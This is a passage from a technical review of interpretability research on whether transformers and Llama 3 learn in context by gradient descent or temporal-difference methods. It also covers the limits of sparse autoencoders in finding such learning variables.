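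Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, proved that training does reach such weights if it starts close enough to them. They also extended the construction to SARSA, a TD method that improves the choice of actions as well as estimating values. Each experience token holds a vector φᵢ describing the current state and action, the discounted vector γφ′ᵢ for the next state and action, and the reward rᵢ. A final token holds the value weights w, which give the Q-value of any state and action as w·φ. SARSA updates these weights by

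δᵢ = rᵢ + γ w·φ′ᵢ − w·φᵢ

w ← w + (α/n) Σᵢ δᵢφᵢ

where n is the number of experiences. The layer does this in one pass. Its weights arrange the final token's query so that the match with experience token i is exactly δᵢ. The value vector from that token is αφᵢ, so the weighted sum, divided by n, is the whole update.

The TD error therefore exists only as an attention score, which the layer computes from two tokens and uses to weight a value vector. The layer never writes the error to the residual stream, so an SAE trained there could find the rewards and the updated value weights but not the individual errors, even though the model uses those errors to run a TD algorithm exactly.

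Liang and Lai trained such layers to imitate SARSA in 5,000 random environments, each with nine states and four actions. The important blocks of the trained weights reached a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the theoretical ones. In 100 new environments, the trained layer improved its choices at almost the same rate as SARSA. With nonlinear attention, a single softmax or ReLU head fell short of SARSA, but two ReLU heads matched it. This is probably because a ReLU score can't be negative, so one head can handle positive errors and the other negative ones.

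### Do these results apply to language models?

Results from these small models may not carry over to pretrained language models. Language models learn to predict text, while researchers trained these transformers on regression problems or to imitate the algorithm itself. The prompts were also unusually convenient. In a second construction, for an algorithm called actor-critic, Liang and Lai supplied some of the terms of the update ready-made. When they replaced those terms with raw inputs, the transformer no longer learned the exact update. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi made the general doubt the title of a position paper in 2024, *Do pretrained transformers learn in-context by gradient descent?*

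Language models can also benefit from examples by recognising a task they already know. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence. Min and colleagues found that replacing the examples' labels with random ones did little harm to performance, which is hard to explain if a model fits a rule to those labels. Wei and colleagues later found that this result depends on model size, with larger models beginning to learn from switched labels.

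Von Oswald and colleagues answer part of the objection. When they restored the softmax and the usual normalisation, the models still resembled gradient descent, though less closely. They also put inputs and answers in separate tokens, as in ordinary text. A two-layer model then used its first layer to copy each answer next to its input, and its performance matched one gradient step. Adding an MLP before the attention layer let the method fit curves as well as straight lines. These results address the architecture and prompt format but not training on text, and the researchers expected gradient descent to explain only part of in-context learning.

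### Context as a change to the weights

Dherin and colleagues offer a more general result, which needs neither linear attention nor a prompt made of examples. Consider the last token of a prompt. Let a be the output of the attention layer at that token when some stretch of the context is missing, and a′ the output when it is present. Let W be the first weight matrix of the MLP that follows. In the simplest version of their result, removing that stretch and changing W by

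ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

leaves the output the same. The proof takes one line. Because aᵀa = ‖a‖²,

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a′ − a) = Wa′

so the rest of the MLP receives the same input as before. ΔW is the product of a column and a row, so it has rank one, and it is the smallest matrix that produces this match. Because of the residual stream, a standard transformer also needs a change to a bias vector. With both changes, a ten-layer transformer gave the same outputs with and without the context, to within about one part in a million.

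Adding the context one token at a time produces a sequence of weight changes, which Dherin and colleagues rewrite as gradient descent. But they point out that this follows from algebra, since any sequence of changes Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + Gᵢ can be written as gradient steps if a new linear loss can be chosen for each step. The identity holds even for a prompt of random words or a network with random weights, where no learning occurs. It also holds whether a model counts rewards or updates Q-values, so it can't show which learning algorithm, if any, a model runs.

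The network also never actually changes its weights, so it stores no change that a researcher could find with a dictionary or patch. Calculating ΔW requires two forward passes, one with the context and one without, and the result is different for each final token.

More specific evidence has to come from what the weight changes do in a particular model. Dherin and colleagues show that in one linear model with hand-set weights, the changes add up to exactly one gradient step on the squared error of the examples. They also compared the implied changes with ordinary fine-tuning in a transformer trained on linear regression. The two reduced test error at similar rates and moved the weights in similar directions. Unlike the identity, this result could have come out differently, so it is evidence about the trained model, although that model was again trained on regression.

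### A strategy without Q-values

In most of this work, the researchers chose the algorithm first and then looked for it. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, instead trained a transformer to solve navigation tasks and then tried to work out how it did so. The model has three layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its prompt is a list of memory tokens from a random walk with a few simple biases. Each token records one move as a state, an action, the next state and the reward. A final query token gives the current state, and the model is trained to predict the best action from there.

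One set of tasks uses a 5×5 grid with a reward in an unknown square. The other uses mazes shaped like binary trees, with up to 127 states and a reward at the end of one branch. Each environment represents its states with new random vectors, so the model can't recognise a place from training and has to learn the layout from the prompt.

The transformer came close to the best possible return after seeing a single reward in the grid, and after only a few in the mazes. Fang and Rajan trained two Q-learning agents on the same moves until their learning converged, and both did worse than the transformer. After seeing only a roundabout route to the reward, the transformer took the shortest path in more than 60% of trials, compared with 2% expected by chance.

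The researchers first tested for value estimates. They trained linear decoders to read the value of the current state, defined as γᵈ, where d is the number of moves to the reward. The decoders worked well in the grid, but they did even better when d was the straight-line distance. The two distances differ because the agent can't move diagonally. A reward one square across and one square up is two moves away but only 1.41 squares away in a straight line, so with γ = 0.8, the current state's value is 0.64 by moves and 0.73 by straight-line distance. The better results with straight-line distance suggest that the decoders were reading the geometry of the grid. In the mazes, the decoded values were accurate only within two or three moves of the reward, too short a range to guide the agent from most states.

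They then tested whether the model plans by tracing a path from its current state to the goal when it has to act. An attribution method, which estimates how much each memory token influences the chosen action, gave high scores to memories near the current state or the goal and low scores to those in between. They also blocked the query token from attending to memories of particular states, one layer at a time. Blocking memories of states in the middle of the path barely hurt performance.

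Further decoding suggested that the model uses a different method for each kind of task. In the grid, the second layer contains the agent's position and its angle to the goal, and the model appears to choose the action that points in that direction. Blocking attention in the second layer to memories near the current state or the goal hurt performance, but blocking it in the first or third layer did not, which suggests that the second layer computes the angle.

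The mazes allow a simpler rule. Only six states, those on the path from the root to the reward, require a left or right turn. From any other state except the reward, the best move is back toward the root, which is the model's default. Linear decoders could predict whether a memory token recorded a move on the path to the reward, and which action would reverse that move. In the last layer, the query token needed only the memories that involved the current state. Limiting these to memories on the path did not affect the output, even when they recorded moves away from the goal, but performance fell when the researchers allowed only memories off the path.

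The model thus appears to mark its memories in advance and look up the mark when it has to act. The memory tokens come before the query and can't attend to it, so the marks can't depend on where the agent will start. Fang and Rajan conclude that the strategy fits neither standard model-free learning, which relies on value estimates, nor standard model-based learning, which plans a path. But the evidence against planning applies only to the moment of decision, and marking the path beforehand could reasonably be called planning. The evidence for the marks is also partly indirect, because blocking attention shows which tokens matter but not which information in them the model uses.

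Searching only for Q-values would have given misleading results in both tasks. In the grid, it would have found a convincing value signal that mostly reflects geometry. In the mazes, it would have found a weak value signal and missed the marks on the memory tokens, which explain the model's choices better.

### The same network with different methods

Training can also lead the same architecture to different methods on the same kind of task. Gibson and colleagues, whose small transformers learned four kinds of solution, varied the number of Markov chains in the training data. Each Markov chain is a table of the probabilities of the next symbol given the current one. The networks learned to recognise which chain had produced a sequence and recall its table when there were few chains, and to estimate the table from the sequence itself when there were many.

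The two mechanisms are easy to tell apart inside the network. In the recognition mechanism, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the second averages these codes into one vector that identifies the chain. When the researchers moved this vector from a chain B sequence into a run on chain A, the network predicted as if the sequence came from chain B. In the estimation mechanism, an induction head averages what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

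The switch happened at about 94 chains. Near that number, networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up using either estimation or recognition, with few in between. Slowing the training of the estimation mechanism roughly doubled the number of chains at which networks came to rely on it. At intermediate numbers of chains, a network could learn to estimate and later switch to recognition. So neither the architecture nor the task determines the algorithm. Gibson and colleagues also show that, in some architectures, a circuit of the averaging type can estimate tables for new chains as well as an induction head can.

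### Known algorithms as a test for dictionaries

Von Oswald, Akyürek, Fang and their colleagues checked their models with weight comparisons, probes and blocked attention, not with sparse dictionaries. The same models would be good for testing dictionaries, because researchers could compare the features with a known algorithm. This could reveal missed variables and false discoveries, which are hard to detect in a large language model. Transformers trained on hidden Markov models allow a similar check, because theory gives the correct belief at every token.

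Anand and colleagues give a transformer a few extra tokens whose vectors carry over from one round to the next, and the model adds to these vectors after each round. In one construction, the model combines the advice of several experts using the weighted majority algorithm, which gives more weight to experts who have often been right. A single token stores the logarithm of every expert's weight, each along its own direction. A second construction, for Q-learning, has one such token for each action, which stores that action's Q-values in every state.

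The correct result for a dictionary is different in each model:

| Model | Where the learning variable is | What a dictionary should find |
|---|---|---|
| Von Oswald and colleagues, hand-set regression layers | Remaining error at each example token | A pair of features, for positive and negative errors, that weaken from layer to layer |
| Liang and Lai, SARSA layer | TD errors in the attention scores | No error feature in the residual stream |
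| Anand and colleagues, weighted majority | Log-weights of all experts in one token | One feature per expert, nearly all active at once |
| Fang and Rajan, tree mazes | Marks on memory tokens, inferred from decoding | A feature that is on for moves along the path to the reward |

The SARSA layer would be a good test for false discoveries. Its residual stream doesn't contain a TD error, but its experience tokens contain rewards, which a method could easily mistake for one.

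The weighted majority model would test whether requiring sparsity itself causes problems. Every expert who has ever been right has a log-weight above zero, so the correct code is dense, which an SAE's loss discourages. Small errors in the reconstructed log-weights also matter. Suppose each correct prediction adds 0.1 to an expert's log-weight, and after 100 rounds one expert has been right 60 times and another 50. Their log-weights are 6 and 5, so the first expert's vote counts e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as much. A dictionary that reconstructed both values as 5.5 could have a low reconstruction error and still lose the difference the algorithm learned.

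A blind test could use the networks of Gibson and colleagues with about 94 training chains. One researcher would train many networks that differ only in their starting weights and record which mechanism each learned. A second researcher, given only the dictionary features and their activity on the training chains, would try to sort the networks by mechanism.

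## What is lost when a dictionary reads one token at a time

A dictionary that identified the algorithm in all of these small networks could still fail on a large language model, whose activations contain far more than the state of one task. An ordinary SAE also encodes each token's vector separately, but learning is a change from one token to a later one. Some of the problems below come from encoding tokens separately, and others would affect any sparse dictionary.

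### Independence over time

The loss of an SAE adds up over tokens. Lubana and colleagues show what this assumes by treating the loss as a problem in Bayesian inference. Suppose hidden codes z₁, …, z_T produce the activations x₁, …, x_T, with some noise. Finding the most probable codes means minimising

−log P(x₁, …, x_T | z₁, …, z_T) − log P(z₁, …, z_T)

If the noise is Gaussian, the first term is the squared reconstruction error, up to constants. The second term then corresponds to the sparsity penalty, λ Σₜ R(zₜ), where R can be the sum of the entries. The SAE's implicit prior is therefore

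P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Πₜ exp(−λ R(zₜ))

This prior is a product of identical factors, one per token, so the codes at different tokens are independent and have the same distribution. An active value feature at one token doesn't make the same feature any more likely at the next, and the expected number of active features is the same at token 5 as at token 500. SAEs that keep the k largest entries fix this number at every token. A variant called BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, so the number can vary between tokens, but its prior still doesn't depend on position.

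Lubana and colleagues compared these assumptions with activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To estimate how many directions the activations occupy, they divided 1 by the mean squared cosine similarity between pairs of activations at the same position in different texts. If activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the result is k. The result rose steadily with token position, but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text. They conclude that later tokens need more features. The measure doesn't quite show this, because it compares different texts. If each text used just one feature from the same set of a thousand, the result would be about a thousand, even though each token would need only one feature.

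They also projected each activation onto the space spanned by earlier ones, and found that the previous 500 tokens explained up to 80% of its variance. Some of this overlap is inevitable. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, 500 random directions would explain about 22% of a random vector's variance, and real activations are concentrated in fewer directions. The projection also uses the current activation to choose the best mix of earlier ones, so it doesn't measure how well earlier activations predict the current one. When they trained an attention module to reconstruct activations from earlier ones, it explained 29% to 40% of the variance, which is still a lot of dependence given that the prior assumes none.

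Data can override a prior, though. An estimate that stays in the residual stream can keep the same feature active. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found signs of this with standard SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. After a feature activates, the residual stream stays more aligned than usual with the feature's direction for some time. This alignment fades more slowly in natural documents than in a control made of sentences from different documents, so it depends partly on continuity between sentences.

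Their second experiment nevertheless shows that an ordinary SAE's code for a token leaves out information about that token's activation that the codes for earlier tokens contain. Adding a weighted copy of the feature activations from a few tokens earlier to the reconstruction of the current token reduced the error on new text. Adding activations from the shuffled documents did not.

The loss seems greatest for information that changes slowly. Lubana and colleagues split activations from short stories into a slow and a fast part with about equal energy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of SAE codes was about 0.36 to the slow part and 0.54 to the fast part. This suggests that an SAE would find a learning algorithm's prediction error, which appears briefly after an outcome, more easily than the value estimate that the error changes.

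To study learning from the prompt directly, they also gave Gemma 2 2B a 500-token random walk on a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words, such as "apple" and "car". The model learned to predict neighbouring words, and a two-dimensional projection of its activations showed the shape of the graph. The SAE codes showed that shape only partly.

The problem may be smaller in layers near the output. Temporal Feature Analysis, the alternative proposed by Lubana and colleagues, splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. About 81% of the way through Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated, and they accept that the assumptions of ordinary SAEs may suit such deep layers.

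### One value, several features

An SAE can reconstruct a quantity well and still have no single feature that tracks it. Suppose the activations near some point vary in m independent ways, but the SAE can use only K features per token, with K smaller than m. A fixed set of K features can produce outputs in only K dimensions, so it can't reconstruct all of these activations without large errors. Lubana and colleagues use this argument to prove that an SAE with low error must switch between different sets of features even for nearby points. If activations become more complex as the context grows, this switching should become more common.

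Curvature has a similar effect even when only one quantity varies. Suppose a model stores a value v as the direction of a vector, which turns through half a circle as v rises from 0 to 1. An SAE that allows one active feature at a time could place five features along this arc, at v = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and use the nearest one for each value. On average, this would leave only 5% of the squared length unexplained.

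As v rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the five features switch on and off in turn. The middle one is inactive until v reaches 0.375, where its activation jumps to 0.92. It rises to 1 at v = 0.5, falls back to 0.92 at 0.625, and then switches off. If all values of v are equally common, its correlation with v is zero. The feature at v = 1 has the highest correlation of the five, and it is only 0.57. Lesioning one feature would also be misleading, because it would affect the model only while v was in that feature's range.

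Claude 3.5 Haiku stores a real quantity in much this way. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, the model has to track the number of characters in the current line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten features for this count, each active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, mostly within six dimensions. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation in these dimensions with the average for a different count, the model changed its line-break prediction. A model that learned by counting rewards would need a similar running total.

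The features preserve the information in this case. For most counts, two or three neighbouring features are active, and together the ten features rebuild the curve closely. A linear probe on the activations predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. But to find the ten features, the researchers averaged each feature's activation at every character count, so they had to know what quantity to look for.

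In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in general defence of SAEs that one with good reconstruction must preserve the geometry of the activations somewhere in its code, but that geometry is hard to find. They trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and looked at continuous quantities such as dates, temperatures and colours. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that were active at ten-year intervals, tracking the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. Reconstructing a quantity usually took many more features than it had dimensions, because the features overlapped and partly repeated one another.

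The researchers also developed a way to find such groups without knowing the quantity in advance. They recorded only whether each feature was on or off, then fitted an Ising model, a tool from physics that estimates how strongly two features tend to occur together or exclude each other after accounting for all the others. By grouping features with strong links of either kind, they recovered temperature and colour, and also found an unexpected scale of uncertainty in scientific text. The pieces of a value estimate should exclude one another in the same way, so the method might find them. However, Bhalla and colleagues regard it as a workaround because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

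A larger dictionary may not solve the problem. In a toy example with a circle, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that an SAE can slightly reduce its loss by dividing the circle among more features, possibly instead of learning rarer ones.

Value estimates may not divide this neatly into features. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* tested four ordered quantities, including bracket depth and the size of numbers, in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models. Features formed neat sequences when the current token was enough to determine the quantity. When the model had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no clear order. A value estimate would also have to combine information from many positions. The character count in Haiku is an exception, since it divides neatly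 even though it depends on all the earlier tokens in the line.

### Features whose meaning depends on the context

Some features track a role that different things fill in different texts. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many of these form pairs with nearly opposite directions, so one feature can represent positive values along an axis and the other negative values, as a pair of features for a signed error would.

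Some pairs of features in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text and switch when the topic changes. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When a language model labelled one of these features, its labels were specific if the examples came from a single text, such as a particular series of books, but vague if they came from different texts, such as "references to specific named entities". Sun and colleagues call these context-binding features and suggest that they work like registers, which hold whatever idea is currently active.

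To test this, they gave the model a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each feature of a pair had been active. They then had the model continue the text once without intervention and once while steering towards each feature. To steer towards a feature, they removed the part of the activation that the pair covers and added the feature's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text. A second language model judged which feature's phrases each continuation was closer to, or marked it as unclear. For the pairs they classed as context-binding, more than 75% of the changes in judgement went in the intended direction.

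The researchers repeated the judging with phrases from other texts. For the 11 pairs they report, the share of unclear judgements rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. If the features had a fixed, easily recognised meaning, phrases from other texts should have worked nearly as well. Some increase was likely anyway, because a continuation about healthcare will not resemble phrases about a casino, whatever the feature encodes. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the features may have a fixed meaning too abstract for people or language models to describe easily.

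A learning algorithm could use such a register for the value of whichever action the text is discussing, or for the current best hypothesis. The feature would have a consistent function but no consistent topic, so a label based on short snippets would miss that function even if the dictionary had captured the feature correctly. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of the dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE, almost no dense features appeared, which suggests that the original ones reflected something real in the model. However, the researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense features.

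A direction can also stop matching its label during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true from false answers to yes/no questions. They included prompts in which the model had to give opposite answers, so that the direction would not simply track what the model was about to say. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. The direction still separated true from false answers to basic science questions correctly, but answers to questions about the model's experience switched sides.

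The researchers argue that this is a problem for SAEs, which rely on a representation keeping its meaning throughout a context. But they fitted the direction with labelled data, so the problem is not specific to SAEs. The direction's meaning may also have stayed the same. They suggest the model may be playing a role that the conversation sets up, and a direction for "true according to the current role" would behave the same way. A feature for value could likewise look correct early in a prompt and wrong later because its label was slightly off.

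### Steps that leave no feature

Part of an algorithm may never appear in the activations that an SAE reads. The SARSA layer is an extreme case, because its TD errors exist only as attention scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses attention to compare the current character count with the line width, which lets it estimate how much room is left on a line. The model represents each of these two quantities along a curve, and Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate one curve to line up with the other at a certain offset. The query and key then match strongly only when the difference between the two numbers falls within a particular range. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate.

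A learning algorithm that subtracts an expected reward from the actual reward makes a similar comparison. Haiku writes the number of characters remaining to the residual stream, where the dictionary has features for it, but a learning algorithm could use this difference between rewards without writing it there.

A variable can also be in the activations but missing from the reconstruction. The SAEs that Lubana and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B explained between 60% and 79% of the variance, depending on the design and the kind of text. A learning variable could account for so little of the variance that missing it would hardly change the training loss. For example, if a value estimate made up 0.1% of the variance, an SAE that missed it entirely might explain 78.9% instead of 79%.

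*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that as a dictionary gains features, its reconstruction error falls towards a constant above zero. For a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, the paper divides this error into three parts: error from features the dictionary lacks, error that a linear function of the activation can predict, and nonlinear error. Searching for the best feature values for each activation, instead of using the encoder's, reduced the nonlinear error only slightly.

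Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee the right features, either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some directions were much more common than others, each SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth, which keeps exactly the k largest entries at every token, recovered 43%. It recovered almost all the directions when they were equally common. A direction representing prediction error in a points game is probably rarely active in ordinary text, so an SAE trained on such text could easily miss it. Training on prompts from the game should help,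 because the direction would be active much more often.

A researcher can check whether the missing part matters by replacing the activation at every token of one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. If the model still learns the game, the reconstruction contains what later layers need. Standard evaluations make the same replacement on general text and measure how well the model predicts the next token. That score could stay high even if the model had stopped learning from the prompt, because most next-token predictions don't depend on that learning.

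### Features from random weights

An SAE can also produce convincing features that don't reflect anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used the labels to judge whether active tokens had been marked correctly. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector.

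The researchers suggest that the features may come from the text itself. Words and topics are already sparse, and a random network may largely preserve that structure or add to it. A feature that responds to a single word can get a clear label and a high score without any learned computation.

However, the trained models' features became less tied to single words in later layers, while the random models' features did not. The result also has exceptions. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap in their smallest models than in their largest. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues accept that some SAE features clearly reflect learned computation, and conclude only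 that the usual scores can't identify which ones.

Korznikov and colleagues later randomised the SAE instead of the model. They fixed either its encoder or its decoder at random values, or trained the decoder while keeping each direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. On real language models, these baselines scored almost as well as fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying concepts from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model. The baseline with limited movement is only partly random, since a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a concept unrelated to that starting point. Even so, good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own variables.

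A search for learning variables needs its own control, which is to repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. Random attention still mixes earlier tokens into later ones, so an untrained model's activations could contain something close to an average of past rewards. A feature might track that average and correlate well with a textbook learner's value estimates, even though the model can't learn the game. The correlation should therefore be clearly higher in the trained model than in the random copy. The random copy can't serve as a baseline for lesions, because it has no learned behaviour to disrupt.

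## Features that follow temporal difference errors in Llama 3

Demircan and colleagues made the most direct search so far for a textbook learning algorithm in a large pretrained model. They chose three tasks that temporal difference (TD) learning can solve, looked in Llama 3 70B for SAE features that follow the algorithm's variables, and switched some of those features off. They conclude that language models implement TD learning to solve reinforcement learning problems in context. Their experiments show that Llama's activations contain signals related to TD errors and that removing these signals harms its predictions. The experiments don't establish whether Llama uses these signals as errors to revise its estimates.

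### From a prompt to a candidate feature

Llama receives a record of each task as text. The researchers saved the residual stream after each of the model's 80 blocks (one attention layer and its MLP) at the token just before each choice, which is "pick" in the game with the orange. They trained a separate SAE for every block and task. They also ran a Q-learning model on the same record, with a discount γ of 0.99, to get a Q-value for each action and a TD error for each step. They correlated every SAE feature with these values and errors and took the best match as a candidate. To lesion a candidate, they replaced its block's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, with that feature set to zero.

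For the two-step game, each SAE was trained on a small set of 18,000 vectors, a number consistent with three versions of the game, 100 runs of each, 30 episodes per run and two choices per episode. The dictionary had 16,384 directions, nearly one for each vector. Training on the game makes its signals common in the data, but does not push the SAE to separate signals that always vary together in that game. If good outcomes always make Llama more confident about its next choice, one feature could represent both the outcome and the confidence. Demircan and colleagues accept that their SAEs are unsuitable for finding reinforcement learning variables in arbitrary tasks. They suggest training SAEs on many such tasks, or fine-tuning general-purpose ones.

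Luck is unlikely to explain these high correlations, even though the search picked the best match from so many features. Each SAE had only a few dozen active features, so the 80 blocks offered perhaps 2,400 candidates. If the 18,000 vectors were independent, the best of 2,400 unrelated features would reach a correlation of only about 0.03. Vectors from the same run resemble one another, but even with just 100 independent observations, the best match would usually stay below 0.4. A more serious problem is that the search also picks up features for anything that correlates with the TD error, such as recent points.

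### The two-step game

Each episode of the game has two choices. The first leads to an apple or an orange and never earns points, and the second ends the episode with a fixed reward. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes. A random policy made the choices in the first seven episodes of each run so that the record included some exploration. After that, the researchers sampled each action from Llama's predicted probabilities. Llama 3 70B did significantly better than chance and often found the best route, while Llama 3 8B stayed roughly at chance.

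The researchers compared several models of Llama's choices by their negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the choices Llama made. Q-learning scored 2,729, and a version with γ = 0, which learns only from immediate reward, scored 2,864. The difference is consistent across runs (p = 0.001) but small, with Q-learning giving a typical choice only 2% to 3% more probability. The advantage must come from the first choice in each episode, which never earns points immediately, so the immediate-reward model can only predict it at chance.

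A repetition model, which predicts choices from how often Llama has picked each action in the same state, scored 5,745. That is worse than the 4,159 that random guessing would score on all 6,000 choices, so the repetition model was easy to beat. If the strength of its repetition effect had been adjustable, the model could have matched random guessing with a strength of zero. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning model in future, because language models tend to repeat themselves.

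The feature that best matched the TD error was in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58, so it accounts for about a third of the error's variance. In two extra versions of the game, the rewards or the transitions change halfway through a run, and the feature jumps after both kinds of change, much as the TD error does. This is useful evidence because a feature for points alone shouldn't respond to an unexpected fruit, but a feature for surprise in general would also respond. Comparing outcomes that are better and worse than expected would distinguish TD error from surprise, because TD error rises for better outcomes and falls for worse ones, while surprise rises for both. The researchers also didn't hold the latest reward fixed while varying the earlier ones.

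The researchers also modified the textbook TD error by averaging it over the last k transitions, because a transformer can look back over many episodes at once. They set k to 4 in this game because it fit Llama's behaviour and activations well, so the correlation of 0.58 partly reflects that choice. Four transitions make up two episodes. If an unexpected reward produces an error of 5 and everything after it goes as expected, the average is about 1.25 at each of the next four choices, whereas an ordinary TD error would appear once and disappear. A feature that follows the average is therefore closer to a memory of how well recent episodes went compared with expectations. Llama could compute something similar by comparing recent points with earlier ones, without storing any Q-values.

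Setting the TD feature to zero before each choice made Llama play significantly worse and made its choices less like those of a Q-learner. As a control, the researchers zeroed the feature with the lowest correlation with the TD error in the same block, which didn't make Llama's choices less like a Q-learner's. They also multiplied the TD feature by −10, which substantially weakened the correlations with both Q-values and TD errors in later blocks.

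### Predicting another agent's moves

In the second task, Llama predicted the moves of other agents instead of playing. The researchers trained 50 Q-learning agents to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal in a 5×5 grid. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for every other move. The prompt gave the agent's coordinates, move and points at each step, and Llama's predictions improved as it saw more steps.

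Llama could have improved just by learning which moves usually follow one another. The researchers therefore kept the moves the same but set the rewards to +1 or −1 at random, and Llama's predictions became worse. Removing the rewards made no difference while the agents were still exploring, but lowered accuracy later. Swapping the plus and minus signs had a smaller effect. These controls show that Llama uses the rewards, but not that most of its predictions depend on them. Including rewards raised the probability Llama gave to the agent's next move by at most about 0.07.

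Throughout the model, SAE features matched the Q-values of the agents that had produced the records better than they matched immediate rewards or the values learned by an agent trained on random rewards. The researchers picked four features from block 40 onwards, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error. Zeroing all four significantly worsened Llama's predictions, while zeroing the least correlated features in the same blocks had little effect.

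These correlations are higher than in the two-step game, but slow drift could explain part of them. In the grid, the researchers used a running average of the TD error over the entire record. They describe the extra smoothing as slight, but after 200 moves, a new error of 1 changes the average by only 0.005. If the Q-values start at zero, the first errors are close to −1 and later ones approach zero as the agent learns, so the average rises gradually. A feature that encodes the length of the record would correlate closely with it. The control with random rewards doesn't rule this out, because errors in that record needn't shrink in the same way. Correlating each feature with the errors from a different agent's record would be a better check.

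The Q-values have a similar problem, because once an agent has learned the grid, a feature for distance to the goal would look like a value feature. With these rewards and γ = 0.99, the best possible values at one, two, three and four moves from the goal are 1, −0.01, −1.01 and −2.00, a drop of almost exactly one per move. In the small transformer that Fang and Rajan studied, value decoders had picked up the geometry of the grid.

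A reviewer proposed another rival, a look-up rule that, for each state, favours the action taken there in the episode with the highest reward. It has no error signal and never updates a value. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices in the two-step game better than the look-up rule did, but in the 5×5 grid, the rule's predictions were very similar to Llama's. The agents always started from the same square and settled into much the same route, so copying the best earlier episode worked well.

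Demircan and colleagues replied with a harder test that used a 7×7 grid and a random starting square in every episode. The look-up rule stayed near chance, while Llama still learned to predict the moves. They also looked at squares that an agent had previously crossed only in the middle of routes from other starting points. For those squares, the look-up rule's predictions were random, while Llama's probabilities matched those of a Q-learning agent that sometimes explores. SAE features also correlated better with Q-values than with look-up values, and the gap was wider in the larger grid.

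This is good evidence against look-up, and the researchers conclude that Llama is doing TD learning. But Llama could be using another strategy. The prompt states the coordinates at each step, so a model that worked out where the goal was could predict a move towards it from any starting square. Adding walls would help to separate this strategy from Q-learning, because the shortest route would then sometimes lead away from the goal and values would no longer follow straight-line distance.

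### A graph without rewards

The third task has no rewards. Llama predicted the next name in random walks over a graph of 15 nodes with arbitrary names, such as "cake" and "horse". The nodes form three communities of five, and each community has two bottleneck nodes that connect it to the other communities. Every node has four neighbours. The researchers gave Llama 20 walks of 401 observations each and trained SAEs on the activations at the commas between names. Using the same token each time removes differences that come from the names themselves.

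TD learning can apply here through the successor representation (SR), which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. The SR is a table M that gives, for each current state s and each possible state s′, the expected discounted number of visits to s′:

M(s, s′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s]

The indicator 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the walk is at s′ at time t and 0 otherwise. The sum starts at t = 0, so it includes the present visit. Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation*, explain that the SR measures closeness in time. Two places on either side of a wall can be close in space, but they are far apart under the SR if the route between them is long.

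A walker on a line of three nodes, A–B–C, moves to a random neighbour at each step. With γ = 0.5 and a start at A, the expected discounted visits are 1.17 to A, 0.67 to B and 0.17 to C. These numbers determine the value of A for any set of rewards. If each visit to C gives a reward of 6 and the other nodes give none, the value of A is 6 × 1/6 = 1.

The TD rule for the SR updates a whole row of the table at once:

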